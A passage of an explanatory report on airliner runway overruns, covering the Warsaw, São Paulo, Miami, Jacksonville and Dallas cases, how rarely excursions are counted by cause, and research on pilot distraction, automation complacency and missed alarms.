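| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot selects full reverse; nothing happens |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main leg compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Speedbrakes are fully up |
| about 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes start to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Engines reach full reverse power |
| 31 | 2,783 m | 72 knots | Aircraft reaches the end of the runway |

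The automation would have released the speedbrakes if each main leg carried at least 6,300 kg or the wheels on both legs turned faster than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the load alone. At the aircraft's speed, the wings were still holding up much of its weight, and the tyres were probably aquaplaning (riding on a film of water) from the start, which would have made the wheels spin up more slowly.

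Speedbrakes put more weight on the wheels when they rise, but these could not rise until the wheels already carried enough weight. The A320 weighed about 58.9 tonnes, and its main landing gear legs had to carry 12.6 tonnes of that, or 21 percent, without help from the speedbrakes. Both legs had to be loaded, which takes longer when an aircraft lands with one wing low in a crosswind. Meanwhile, the aircraft covered 755 m and slowed by only 16 knots.

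The Main Commission concluded that the first contact gave the crew the false impression that both main legs were on the ground. The nosewheel touched down three seconds later, which can only have strengthened that impression. The pilot flying tried the brakes as soon as the right wheels touched and, when they failed to work, asked the other pilot to help. He also selected reverse promptly. Distraction is a poor explanation for this landing, since the pilots went straight to the devices they needed. They misjudged the state of the aircraft, and they could not directly feel how much load each leg was carrying.

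The pilots could also do little by hand. According to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, an online account of the crash, they could not activate the speedbrakes, reversers or wheel brakes for nine seconds. The crew could have switched off the anti-skid to select an alternate mode in which the wheel brakes did not depend on wheel speed. On a flooded runway this might well have locked the wheels, as it did for the A321 crew who switched off their anti-skid in heavy rain. The commission criticised the pilots for trying only to brake when they could have gone around (climbed away for another attempt).

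The wheels normally had to spin up before the wheel brakes would work, but the commission's report gives two different thresholds. In its account of the flight, the brakes need the same 72-knot wheel speed as the speedbrakes. In its technical description, they instead need the wheels on both landing gear legs to exceed 80 percent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

If the devices had deployed promptly, the aircraft might only just have stopped on the runway. Once the speedbrakes were up, it slowed at an average of about 2 m/s² as far as the end of the runway. At the same rate from two seconds after first contact, it would have stopped roughly 20 m before the end, but the grip along the runway is too uncertain to be sure. The speed, the tailwind and the long touchdown had used up nearly all the margin, and the delay while the devices were locked used up the rest. The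 A320 hit an embankment 90 m past the end. The training captain in the right seat and one passenger died, and fire destroyed much of the aircraft.

### São Paulo, 2007: one thrust lever forward

TAM flight 3054, another A320, landed on a wet runway at Congonhas airport in the middle of São Paulo on 17 July 2007. Its main legs compressed normally, but it failed to meet the condition for the thrust levers, the two side-by-side levers on the centre console that set engine power.

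The A320's speedbrakes rise automatically only if both thrust levers are at idle, or if one is in reverse and the other at idle. This keeps them down if a pilot pushes the levers forward just after touchdown, because that pilot is probably going around and would need full lift from the wings. The autobrake activates only after the command that raises the speedbrakes, so one lever out of place can keep both systems from working.

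Before the flight, mechanics had locked out a faulty reverser on the right engine, which the rules allowed. On landing, the pilot flying moved the left lever to idle and then into reverse. The flight data recorder shows the right lever still in its climb position. The speedbrakes therefore stayed down and the autobrake stayed off, while the right engine kept pushing the aircraft forward. The aircraft left the runway at high speed, crossed a main road and hit a building. All 187 people aboard and 12 people on the ground died.

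The pilot monitoring announced within seconds that only one reverser was working, which the crew expected, and that the speedbrakes had not come out. This was the correct callout, which the captain at Jackson Hole never made, but the pilot flying still had to work out why the speedbrakes had not come out. If the right lever was where the recorder data showed it, the cause was visible on the console. However, a pilot who knew that the right reverser was out of action had less reason to think about that lever.

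The pilots could have pulled the right thrust lever back to idle, which would have both let the speedbrakes deploy and cut the forward thrust. They did use the brake pedals, which worked without the autobrake, but braking could not stop the aircraft on a wet runway with little weight on the wheels and one engine still producing forward thrust.

The recorder stores an electrical signal that represents the lever's position, so Brazilian investigators also considered a fault in the sensing system, but they thought it much less likely than a lever left forward. Scarinci and colleagues attribute the crash to unsafe interactions between the control logics of the throttle and the propulsion system, and to possible deficiencies on the crew's part. This description also fits the speedbrakes. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they left a landing aircraft without speedbrakes or autobrake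 because of one lever.

### Miami, 2026: an unsettled signal

21 Air flight 7598, a Boeing 767 freighter flying for Amazon, overran runway 30 at Miami on 6 September 2026. It hit two vehicles on a road outside the airport, killing five people and seriously injuring three. The two pilots had minor injuries. The NTSB has not determined a cause and has made no finding of distraction.

The trouble began well before the aircraft reached the runway, according to the summary of the cockpit voice recording in the NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026). About 70 seconds before touchdown, one pilot cautioned that the aircraft was too fast, and kept raising the issue for the rest of the flight. The other pilot did not consistently answer. Automatic warnings of a high sink rate and of terrain followed, and a pilot called for the final flap setting only about ten seconds before touchdown.

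Thunderstorms were moving through the area. The weather station recorded a wind from 190 degrees at 17 knots, gusting to 26, according to *NTSB*, an article on the aviation site AVweb (Ryan, 2026). On runway 30, that wind is mostly a crosswind from the left, with a tailwind component of roughly 6 to 9 knots. The controller cleared the flight to land without giving the wind, although FAA rules required controllers to give it when there was a tailwind.

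*Publicado el iforme preliminar sobre el accidente del Boeing 767* (Wicho, 2026), a Spanish-language post on the blog Microsiervos, summarises the preliminary report that the NTSB released on 1 October. The 767 crossed the threshold at about 105 feet and a ground speed of 177 knots, where 50 feet and 145 knots would be typical. The left main wheels touched down about 3,750 feet along the runway at about 160 knots, and the right ones 70 feet later. The air/ground signal then alternated between "air" and "ground" for about seven seconds before settling on "ground" with about 2,730 feet of runway left.

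The preliminary report gives a different order of touchdown from the NTSB's 9 September update, which said that the nosewheel and right main wheels touched first, at 158 knots, and the left main wheels 11 seconds later. The preliminary report is more recent, although the NTSB's web page on the accident, marked as updated on 1 October, still shows the September timeline. The wind somewhat supports the revised order, since pilots landing in a crosswind from the left normally put the left wheels down first.

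On the 767, both main landing gear legs must be on the ground before armed speedbrakes can rise or the reversers can open, according to Travel Extra's *NTSB reveals Air Boeing 767 crew attempted go-around before over-running Miami runway* (2026). An alternating signal could therefore have kept both from deploying. But a pilot can raise the speedbrakes by hand and use the wheel brakes without the automatic system. The crew braked manually, beginning at 146 knots, but the speedbrakes and reversers never deployed.

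About eight seconds later, at 120 knots and with 930 feet of runway left, the crew released the brakes and pushed the throttles forward to go around. Some four seconds after that, they pulled the throttles back to idle and braked again, with 415 feet left. The 767 left the pavement at 113 knots and stopped about 1,200 feet beyond the end. (The NTSB is also examining why there was no arresting bed, a strip of crushable material that slows an overrunning aircraft.)

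Slowing from 146 to 120 knots over eight seconds takes about 1,800 feet, which is also the distance between the point where the signal settled and the point where the crew released the brakes. So the signal appears to have settled at about the time they started braking, and they then had about eight seconds of steady "ground" signal with neither speedbrakes nor reversers. The alternation alone accounts only for the absence of these devices before then, unless it left one locked, as it did with the reversers at Jackson Hole. Otherwise, their absence during braking depends on whether the pilots had armed the speedbrakes and whether either of them pulled the reverse levers.

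When the signal settled, stopping on the remaining runway would have required a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², slightly more than a medium autobrake setting provides and less than maximum pedal braking on a dry surface. The aircraft slowed at about 1.7 m/s². The abandoned go-around made the overrun worse, but even if the crew had kept braking at the same rate, they would have left the pavement at about 104 knots.

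What the pilots saw and believed during those seconds is unknown. Chihoon Shin, who leads the investigation, said in September that his team needed the crew's account to understand how they had handled the controls, according to Travel Extra. A late, fast approach can keep crews from doing the checks in which they arm the speedbrakes, as at Midway in 2011, but it is too early to assume that this happened at Miami.

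### How strict should the conditions be?

After Warsaw, Airbus reduced the load that each main leg must carry from 6.3 tonnes to 2, according to *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2018). For an aircraft of the same weight, the main legs together would then need to carry about 7 percent of the total, down from 21. An airborne wheel carries no load, so even 2 tonnes is good evidence that the aircraft is on the runway. But a more sensitive rule can also start the panels rising after a light touch, and if the aircraft then bounces, it may lose lift while back in the air.

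Manufacturers handle bounces differently. The 757 switches quickly back to "air", which protects an aircraft that has really left the ground but can interrupt a device during an ordinary landing. Embraer holds the "ground" signal for five seconds so that a small bounce doesn't cancel the speedbrakes, but the signal may then be wrong for a few seconds if the crew decides to go around. Embraer's requirement for idle thrust covers that case. A similar rule kept the speedbrakes down at São Paulo, but without Embraer's requirement, a long hold on the ground signal would be much more hazardous.

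Requiring several sensors to agree makes a false "ground" signal less likely but a false "air" signal more likely. Thomas, who teaches safety engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a Learjet 60 whose tyres disintegrated during take-off in South Carolina in 2008. The pilots selected reverse thrust to try to stop, but the tyre failure had damaged sensors on the landing gear. The control system therefore registered the aircraft as airborne, kept the reversers shut and increased the engines' thrust. Four of the six people aboard died. This was a rejected take-off, but damaged sensors could have the same effect on landing.

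There is still a good argument for strict rules. A reverser that opens in flight can kill everyone aboard, while one that opens late on the runway usually only lengthens the landing roll, and many overruns, like the one at Jackson Hole, hurt nobody. But this argument holds only if the ground beyond the runway is open. São Paulo had a road and a building there, and Miami had a road, so people on the ground died.

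A strict rule also does less harm if pilots can override it, as they can with Boeing's speedbrake lever. A manual override is harder to allow for reversers, because a mistaken pull in flight could be catastrophic. The pilots at Warsaw already had their reverse levers fully back, so they had no further command to give.

Thomas notes that the software at Warsaw operated exactly as its designers intended. He argues that engineers had examined the individual parts carefully, provided redundant sensors and computers, and run tests that simulated single failures. Such tests can confirm that the software tolerates a broken sensor and waits for several sensors to agree. But they can all pass without anyone trying a landing in which every sensor works, one landing gear leg is lightly loaded and the wheels are sliding on water.

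## How common is the problem, and how much can accident reports prove?

Runway excursions are rare, and the organisations that count them do not keep a separate count of those in which distraction kept the pilots from using a stopping device. The evidence that distraction causes overruns therefore comes from a few detailed investigations, nearly all of landings that ended badly.

### How often aircraft leave the runway

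Airliners had seven runway excursion accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, a summary from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), also counted seven and listed excursions among the year's most common kinds of accident. Both recorded one fatal excursion, which by IATA's count killed two people, neither of them aboard the aircraft.

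The two organisations define accidents differently, so ICAO recorded 85 of all kinds that year and IATA recorded 51. The same seven excursions make up 14 percent of IATA's total and 8 percent of ICAO's. IATA's *Runway Safety* web page gives an average for 2010 to 2014, and its latest annual report gives a total of 98 for the ten years to 2025.

| Period | Source | Excursion accidents per year | Share of all accidents |
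|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | IATA | 18 | 22 percent |
| 2016–2025 | IATA | about 10 | 20 percent |
| 2025 | IATA | 7 | 14 percent |
| 2025 | ICAO | 7 | 8 percent |

The long-term fall is encouraging, but the yearly numbers are small and vary widely. IATA recorded no excursion accidents in 2021, but recorded five times as many in 2024 as in 2023.

IATA's *Runway Excursion Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that 80 percent of the 104 runway excursions between 2015 and 2024 happened on landing. About 45 percent of the 104 were overruns. That is fewer than five a year worldwide, and some of those happened on take-off.

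### Why distraction is missing from the figures

For the same assessment, IATA reviewed 48 final reports on excursion accidents and classified the human errors using the standard Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Nearly 90 percent of the accidents involved human error, and 80 percent involved the weather, the state of the runway or a failing system. The most prominent errors were "thrust lever misuse" among skill errors and persisting with a landing among decision errors.

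"Spoilers not deployed" and misjudged braking are also on IATA's list, but neither IATA's discussion nor ICAO's summary gives a figure for either. So there is no good published estimate of the share of excursions that result from late or missing use of stopping devices, let alone the share that involve distraction. The nearest category in IATA's annual report is "situation awareness and management of information", which contributed to 29 percent of all accidents in 2025. That category could cover both a captain who never looked at the speedbrake lever and one who misread the weather an hour earlier.

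Some of IATA's classifications are odd. It counts undeployed spoilers as decision errors, but the captain at Jackson Hole thought the speedbrakes were up, so he never decided to leave them down. Another analyst could reasonably have classified his mistake as a lapse of attention, which the scheme treats as a skill error.

The NTSB's vocabulary varies too. Its Jackson Hole report describes the pilots as "distracted", "confused" and "focused", and states that they "tunneled their attention". When another 737 crew forgot to arm the speedbrakes at Jacksonville in 2019, the board's formal findings were "cognitive overload" and "forgotten action/omission". A search of the findings for "distraction" would miss that landing, although it began much like the one at Midway in 2011.

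Even a short count of events can contain errors. In the summary of its Jackson Hole report, the NTSB counted three other events in which distracted pilots did not make sure the speedbrakes deployed, but it apparently included the 2005 Midway landing by mistake.

Accident totals leave out some of the most informative landings. The NTSB classed the 2010 landing at Jackson Hole, where a 757 overran into soft snow, and the 2011 landing at Midway as incidents, a less serious category than accidents. Nobody was hurt in either.

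Many of the accidents that are counted are never fully explained. According to IATA, investigators had completed only 63 percent of the 203 accident investigations opened between 2019 and 2023. IATA also cautions that it often has to classify accidents before the investigations end. Of the 17 excursion accidents it lists for 2019, seven still had no published final report by mid-2025, including two of the six landing overruns.

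The five best-documented cases of distraction all come from the United States, although airlines from Asia-Pacific, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean had 65 percent of the decade's excursions. This probably has more to do with the depth of the NTSB's reports than with American pilots being especially prone to distraction.

### The failures that crews catch

Investigators mostly study failures that pilots did not correct in time. A rare exception is a landing on 31 March 2011, when another crew noticed and corrected the same speedbrake fault on the Jackson Hole aircraft.

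The two landings make a weak experiment, even though they involved the same aircraft and the same defect, with no distraction the second time. The NTSB describes the March landing only in a footnote, which doesn't give the airport, the runway length or whether the reversers opened normally. The March crew may also have heard about the overrun three months earlier and been watching the lever more closely than usual.

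The board was particularly interested in this landing because it was already investigating the aircraft. Its first examination of the speedbrake system had found nothing to explain the first failure. Without the second failure, investigators might never have found the loose pin, and the pilots' part in the overrun might have looked larger than it was.

Other crews' successes are less well documented. After the discovery, airlines sent the clutch's manufacturer 32 units for repair. Two came with the complaint that the automatic speedbrakes had failed to deploy, but neither had the Jackson Hole defect. Presumably somebody noticed and reported each failure, and no overrun followed.

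Suppose automatic speedbrakes failed on one landing in every 100,000, a rate invented for illustration. Airlines would then have had nearly 400 failures in 2025, a year with seven excursion accidents of all kinds. Either crews would have caught almost all of the failures, or most would have happened on runways long enough for the aircraft to stop safely anyway. Accident reports cannot show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for how well pilots monitor.

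### Jacksonville, 2019: late speedbrakes on a flooded runway

Miami Air International flight 293, a Boeing 737 with 143 people aboard, landed in heavy rain at Jacksonville Naval Air Station in Florida on 3 May 2019. The captain was flying while supervising the first officer, who had 18 hours of experience on the 737. During the Landing checklist the first officer said "speedbrakes ah armed", but the lever was not in the armed position. A mechanic riding in the cockpit did not recall seeing the green light that comes on when the speedbrakes are armed.

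According to the NTSB, the aircraft was 17 knots too fast as it crossed the threshold, and touched down at a ground speed of 180 knots. The captain selected reverse thrust on the one working reverser about three seconds later. As at Midway in 2011, this most likely raised the unarmed speedbrakes. They came up about four seconds after touchdown, roughly three seconds later than they would have if the crew had armed them. The 737 ran off the end of the runway, hit a seawall and came to rest in the St. Johns River. One person had a minor injury.

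The crew were overloaded, forgot the speedbrakes and overran the runway, but the NTSB's performance study suggests that the flooded runway, rather than their lapses, caused the overrun. If the runway had given the "good" braking that Boeing's manual assumes for a wet surface, the aircraft would have stopped with about 17 percent of the runway left, despite its speed, the tailwind and the late speedbrakes. It would have overrun the flooded runway even if it had touched down in the right place at the right speed in calm air.

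The tyres had very little grip. The braking coefficient was between about 0.04 and 0.09, and for much of the landing roll it was below 0.08, the FAA's figure for ice.

A rough calculation also suggests that prompt speedbrakes would not have stopped the aircraft on the runway. It took about 27 seconds to cover the 6,400 feet from touchdown to the end of the runway. If it slowed at a constant rate, it was still doing about 100 knots at the end and needed about 2,800 feet more to stop. Raising the speedbrakes on time could have shortened the stop by no more than about 900 feet, the distance the aircraft would have covered in the three-second delay if it had not slowed at all.

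The NTSB said the probable cause was an extreme loss of braking friction due to heavy rain and the depth of water. It mentioned the late speedbrakes only as one factor that made the aircraft hit the seawall harder.

### Dallas, 2024: brakes that had failed

American Airlines flight 1632, a 737 with 104 people aboard, overran a runway at Dallas/Fort Worth on 10 February 2024. It touched down at a normal 150 knots and left the runway at 30 knots, according to FLYING's *Faulty Brake Install Blamed for Boeing 737 Overrun*. The autobrake had disengaged shortly after touchdown. AirlineGeeks' *Maintenance Error Led to American 737 Overrun* (2025) quotes the captain asking, "Do you got any brakes on your side?" and the first officer answering, "No."

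The exchange is very similar to the one at Midway in 2011. The Dallas pilots were right about the brakes, but at Midway the brakes were working and the speedbrakes were stowed. Someone who heard only the two voice recordings could not have told which crew had misunderstood the problem.

Investigators traced the overrun to the landing gear. Four days before the overrun, mechanics had replaced the aircraft's steel brakes with carbon ones. The NTSB's preliminary findings pointed to misconnected hydraulic lines, and its final report in November 2025 confirmed this. The mechanics had swapped two brake hoses on the right landing gear and crossed the wiring of two wheel-speed sensors on the left.

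The travel blogger Gary Leff (2025) explains in his summary of the final report that when a wheel began to skid, the anti-skid system released the brake on the wheel next to it. The skidding wheel stayed locked, and both outboard tyres failed. The aircraft had made about 17 flights since the work, probably because the fault did little harm until a wheel started to skid.

The NTSB attributed the overrun to improper maintenance and the lack of a test that would have revealed the crossed connections. The Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Brakes Aren’t Working’* says the aircraft had only minor damage and nobody was injured.

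Leff lists three earlier excursions that followed crossed anti-skid wiring, including one by a United Airlines A320 in 2008. This was apparently the excursion at Jackson Hole that February. The NTSB database gives its defining event as a system malfunction, so a search for runway excursions by defining event would not return it.

### From a distracted crew to a cause

To show that a crew was distracted, investigators need evidence of where the pilots' attention went. That evidence is fairly strong for Jackson Hole, because the voice recorder captured the captain taking over the reverse levers, but much weaker for Little Rock, because the crew might have missed the speedbrakes even in calm conditions.

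To show that distraction caused an overrun, investigators must establish that the neglected device could have stopped the aircraft in time and that an undistracted pilot would probably have used it. Performance calculations are a very good way to settle the first point. Boeing's figures show that speedbrakes could have kept the Jackson Hole aircraft on the runway, while the figures for Jacksonville show that the crew's lapse made little difference to whether the aircraft overran.

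Boeing's program could simulate raising the speedbrakes at touchdown, but no calculation can settle the second point, whether the captain would have looked at the lever again after calling "deployed" if he had had nothing else to do. The NTSB thought he most likely would have. The March 2011 crew's success gives that view some support, but it is only one landing.

Calculations also depend on which alternatives investigators choose to test. At Jacksonville, the NTSB varied the amount of water on the runway, the speed and the touchdown point. It also found that the approach was so unstable that the airline's rules required the crew to go around. Doing so would have prevented that overrun, though a better-flown second attempt on the same runway might also have ended in the river. The board treated the decision to continue as not directly causal, because the aircraft would have overrun even after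 a well-flown landing due to the water. That is reasonable, but an investigator more interested in crew decisions could have given the unstable approach more weight without disputing the calculations.

### What ordinary flights can add

Voluntary reports cover some landings that investigators never examine. Pilots describe incidents in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. A pilot can also report what no flight recorder could show, such as that he was looking at the reverser lights when he should have been watching the speedbrake lever.

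Researchers have used the reports to study divided attention. The NTSB's Jackson Hole report cited a 1998 article about cockpit interruptions and distractions, published in the reporting system's bulletin. Robert Sumwalt, one of the article's three authors, was later one of the board members who decided the Jackson Hole case.

Pilots' reports cannot show how common a problem is. Pilots choose whether to file them, nobody routinely checks their accuracy, and a well-known accident may prompt more reports on the same subject. More fundamentally, pilots cannot report errors they never notice. A pilot might call "deployed" too early on a long, dry runway and never discover that the speedbrakes stayed down.

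Flight-data monitoring could provide two rates that accident reports lack: how often the speedbrakes fail to rise promptly after touchdown, and how often crews then raise them. Many airlines routinely download recorded data from their aircraft and search it for unusual events. An airline whose recorders store the speedbrake position could count the landings on which the panels did not rise within three seconds of touchdown, and measure how long the crew took to raise them. It could then compare short runways with long ones, or landings with and without a reverser fault.

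IATA urges airlines to develop their monitoring this way. For example, low, cycling brake pressure can show that the tyres have reached the limit of their grip, and recorded pedal inputs show how hard the pilots were trying to brake. After the LaGuardia accident, the NTSB studied 80 other landings using the same approach.

IATA warns that crosswinds are hard to work out from an aircraft's sensors, and airlines seldom publish their monitoring results. The monitoring data also don't include cockpit audio, so an airline could learn that a speedbrake lever stayed forward for six seconds, but not whether the pilot monitoring had called "no spoilers", called "deployed" or been talking to the tower.

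## Why do experienced pilots miss a device that has not deployed?

The NTSB gave two explanations for why the captain at Jackson Hole missed that the speedbrakes had not deployed. In one, the stuck reversers distracted him. In the other, automatic devices had worked on so many earlier landings that he expected them to work again and watched them less closely. The NTSB cited only the distraction in its formal finding of cause, but it used both explanations in its analysis.

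The order of events suggests that expectation and distraction explain different parts of the failure. When the captain called "deployed", he apparently did not yet know that anything was wrong with the reversers, since he went on to announce that they had opened. Their failure could hardly have distracted him, so expectation better explains the false speedbrake callout. Distraction explains why neither pilot noticed the speedbrake lever over the next 27 seconds, even though both remarked that the aircraft was not slowing.

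Experiments support both distraction and dependence on automation as explanations. They also suggest that the two are hard to separate, because relying on a device does the most harm when a person is busy with something else.

### Calling out what usually happens

Some of the best evidence on how pilots perform checks on routine flights comes from *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* by Dismukes and Berman (2010). Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight, but each flight offers so many opportunities for error that the error rate was probably well below 1 percent.

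In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said that it was correctly set when it was not. Dismukes and Berman think several mental processes could be responsible. A pilot may remember setting a switch on an earlier flight and mistake that for a memory of this one. The response may also become so automatic that the pilot says it before checking. Or, in what they call "looking without seeing", the pilot may look straight at the switch and perceive it in its usual position even when it is not, especially if the glance is short.

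The captain at Jackson Hole probably looked, since the NTSB thought he saw the speedbrake lever begin to move. For the first fraction of a second, a lever that is about to stop looks the same as one that will travel all the way. A pilot who has watched thousands of complete movements can easily announce that the speedbrakes have deployed after seeing the lever only start to move.

The closest parallel in Berman's notes is the "one thousand feet to go" callout, which the pilot monitoring must make as an airliner climbs or descends towards its assigned altitude. The pilot has only a few seconds to make it, and a chime sounds at about the same moment. Crews omitted the callout, or made it only after the chime, about a third of the time. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the chime's reliability may encourage complacency. The autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway, so missing the call had no consequences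 for the crews.

Dismukes and Berman examined the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights, and 460 had no discernible effect except to weaken a safeguard. Early speedbrake callouts probably have as little effect. If the lever always completes its travel, a pilot who calls "deployed" too soon gets the same result as one who waits, so pilots get very little feedback that would correct the habit.

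Even a veteran pilot may never have seen the automatic speedbrakes fail. The Jackson Hole captain had almost 10,800 hours on the 757. If his flights averaged three hours, those hours included about 3,600 landings. At the invented failure rate of one landing in 100,000 used earlier, he had less than a 4 percent chance of ever having seen a failure.

Rarity alone makes people miss things, even in tasks that last only seconds. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. These figures do not apply directly to pilots, who check one lever in a known place instead of searching a cluttered image. But the experiment shows that people can miss something rare without being bored or tired.

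Berman saw no monitoring or checklist deviations during the landing phase of his 60 flights. This is mildly reassuring, but 60 landings are too few to rule out a problem. If one landing in 20 had included a visible lapse, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. More importantly, an observer can hardly detect a premature callout when the device works, because the lever moves aft a moment after the pilot says "deployed". Berman also judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, but a pilot can glance at a speedbrake lever on the centre console by moving only the eyes.

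### How another task takes over

In *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (1998), Key Dismukes, Grant Young and Robert Sumwalt studied 107 confidential reports that pilots had sent to NASA about incidents in which crews neglected one task while attending to another. In 69 percent of cases, the neglected task was monitoring the aircraft or the pilot controlling it.

Ninety percent of the competing activities fell into four groups, and most of these were things a conscientious crew should be doing. Communication was the most common, appearing in 68 of the 107 reports, and most of the conversations were about the flight. Head-down work, such as programming the flight computer, occupied the monitoring pilot in 22 reports. Abnormal events, such as an equipment fault, played a part in 19, and searching for other aircraft played a part in 11. A report could involve more than one activity.

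One explanation is that people perform tasks in two ways, through conscious control or practised skill. Conscious control is slow and handles roughly one thing at a time, while practised skills run almost automatically, quickly and with little effort. An experienced pilot can therefore do two familiar things together, particularly after practising them as a pair. But conscious control is needed when a situation is new or threatening, or when a person has to override a habit. For example, a commuter who means to take a different route home may drive past the turning out of habit.

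Pilots can easily do the checks in a normal landing roll from habit. The pilot monitoring checks the speedbrake lever, then the reverser lights, and makes the same callouts every time. A stuck reverser breaks this routine and requires conscious attention, which leaves the remaining checks to habit. At Jackson Hole, the captain had already made his speedbrake callout, and nothing in the normal sequence would have prompted him to check the speedbrakes again.

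Crews also forget things they intended to do. In one example from *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, a controller asks a crew descending through 4,500 feet to report when they reach 3,000. The crew then quickly resolve a traffic alert, but pass 3,000 feet without reporting. They would have recognised the instruction if someone had reminded them of it, but the intention had dropped out of conscious thought during the interruption and no cue brought it back.

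Forgetting of this kind fits the 2011 Midway landing better than the one at Jackson Hole. The Midway crew normally ran the checklist after setting the flaps, and a delay with the flaps removed that cue. The Jackson Hole captain believed he had completed the check, so he had no pending task to forget. A reminder to check the speedbrakes would help a pilot who has forgotten but might do little for one who is sure they are up.

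Urgency makes it even harder to return to a neglected task. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt write that people's attention normally narrows in urgent or threatening situations, which makes them less flexible and less able to analyse an unusual problem. They consider distraction from other duties one of the biggest hazards of an abnormal event. At Jackson Hole, the only other person on the flight deck also spoke the interruption aloud, in a strained voice. A NASA researcher, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes people as "hard-wired" to respond to interruptions, especially verbal ones.

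Like other voluntary reports, these cannot show how often any of this happens. Pilots are more likely to report mistakes that air traffic controllers can see, such as flying through an assigned altitude, than mistakes that no one outside the cockpit can see. The reports also rely on the pilots' own explanations, and pilots may find it easier to write that they were distracted than that they assumed the device had worked.

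### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Simulator experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides what happens and when. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), Frédéric Dehais and colleagues tested whether pilots under pressure would miss an audible alarm. Each of 28 general aviation pilots made two simulated landings. An alarm sounded during both, once in an otherwise uneventful approach and once while the pilot was dealing with dangerous windshear.

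All 28 pilots noticed the alarm on the uneventful approach. In the windshear, 11 of them (39 percent) neither reported the alarm nor reacted properly. The researchers call this "inattentional deafness", a failure to notice a clearly audible sound because attention is elsewhere.

The design helps test common explanations for ignored alarms. *The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness* lists three: pilots distrust systems that give false alarms, they find the noise so stressful that they silence it without thinking about its meaning, or age and years of engine noise have damaged their hearing. Hearing loss cannot easily explain why the same people heard the alarm on one landing and missed it on another, when the obvious difference between the landings was the workload. General distrust of alarms is also a poor explanation, unless the windshear made pilots more distrustful.

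Only three of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm had already encountered it on the uneventful approach. The other eight flew the windshear landing first. Recent experience with the alarm evidently made it easier to notice.

The 39 percent is not a good estimate of how often airline crews would miss an alarm. With 28 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths. Most general aviation pilots have less experience than airline captains, and an airliner has a second pilot who might hear the alarm. The figure also counts any pilots who noticed the alarm, failed to act and later forgot it, along with those who never noticed it.

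Later studies looked more closely at workload. Fabre, Peysakhovich and Causse played sounds unrelated to the flying while pilots flew approaches and landings in an A320 simulator. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots listened for alarms in a moving simulator at low and high workload while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people performed a simulated aviation task at three levels of mental load. The researchers also varied the number of different alert tones from one to three, because pilots must tell many sounds apart in a real cockpit.

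No alarm sounded when the speedbrakes on the Jackson Hole 757 failed to deploy. The lever moved briefly and returned to its armed position. If a substantial minority of pilots can miss an alarm when they are busy, it is not surprising that two busy pilots overlooked a lever in the wrong position.

### What reliable automation does to monitoring

The NTSB cited three research papers from the early 1990s to support its remarks about reliance on automation. The most important, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), provided the first experimental evidence that reliable automation can make people worse at noticing its failures.

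Forty volunteers used a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched a set of gauges for malfunctions. An automatic routine also monitored the gauges and handled most malfunctions, but the volunteers had to spot any it missed.

For some volunteers, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88 percent or about 56 percent. For others, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Each volunteer worked four 30-minute sessions.

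After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation kept changing caught about 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with constant automation caught about 33 percent. All the volunteers had the same gauges and other tasks and had worked for the same length of time, so neither task difficulty nor session length can explain the difference. The groups differed in whether the automation's behaviour gave people a reason to keep checking it.

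A second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, volunteers detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Reliable automation therefore left people able to monitor, but when they had too much to do, it led them to shift attention away from the task it seemed to be handling.

This result makes the two accounts of Jackson Hole seem much more compatible. The captain had good reason to trust the speedbrakes and an urgent reason to look elsewhere. With nothing else to do, he might have watched the speedbrake lever all the way back, however much he trusted it. He might also have glanced at the speedbrakes again while struggling with the reversers if he had distrusted them.

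The other two papers the NTSB cited, by John Lee and Neville Moray, examine how trust in automation develops and how it affects people's use of automation. Participants ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant and could control the pumps by hand or leave them to the automation. In the 1992 study, trust fell when the researchers introduced faults, then recovered only gradually because it depended on earlier trust as well as current performance. In 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability, and manual control when they trusted it less.

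These experiments help explain how years of normal landings could build up an expectation too strong for a single flight to weaken. They are less directly relevant to why a pilot fails to look. Airline pilots do not decide on each landing whether they trust the speedbrakes enough to use them, since procedure requires them to arm the system. A person can also trust a device completely and still check it, as many drivers do with a locked car door.

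### Taking the automation's word for it

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied a closely related problem, automation bias, in which people rely on an automatic aid instead of looking for themselves. It leads people to fail to act because the aid did not prompt them (an omission error), or to follow the aid when other information shows that it is wrong (a commission error).

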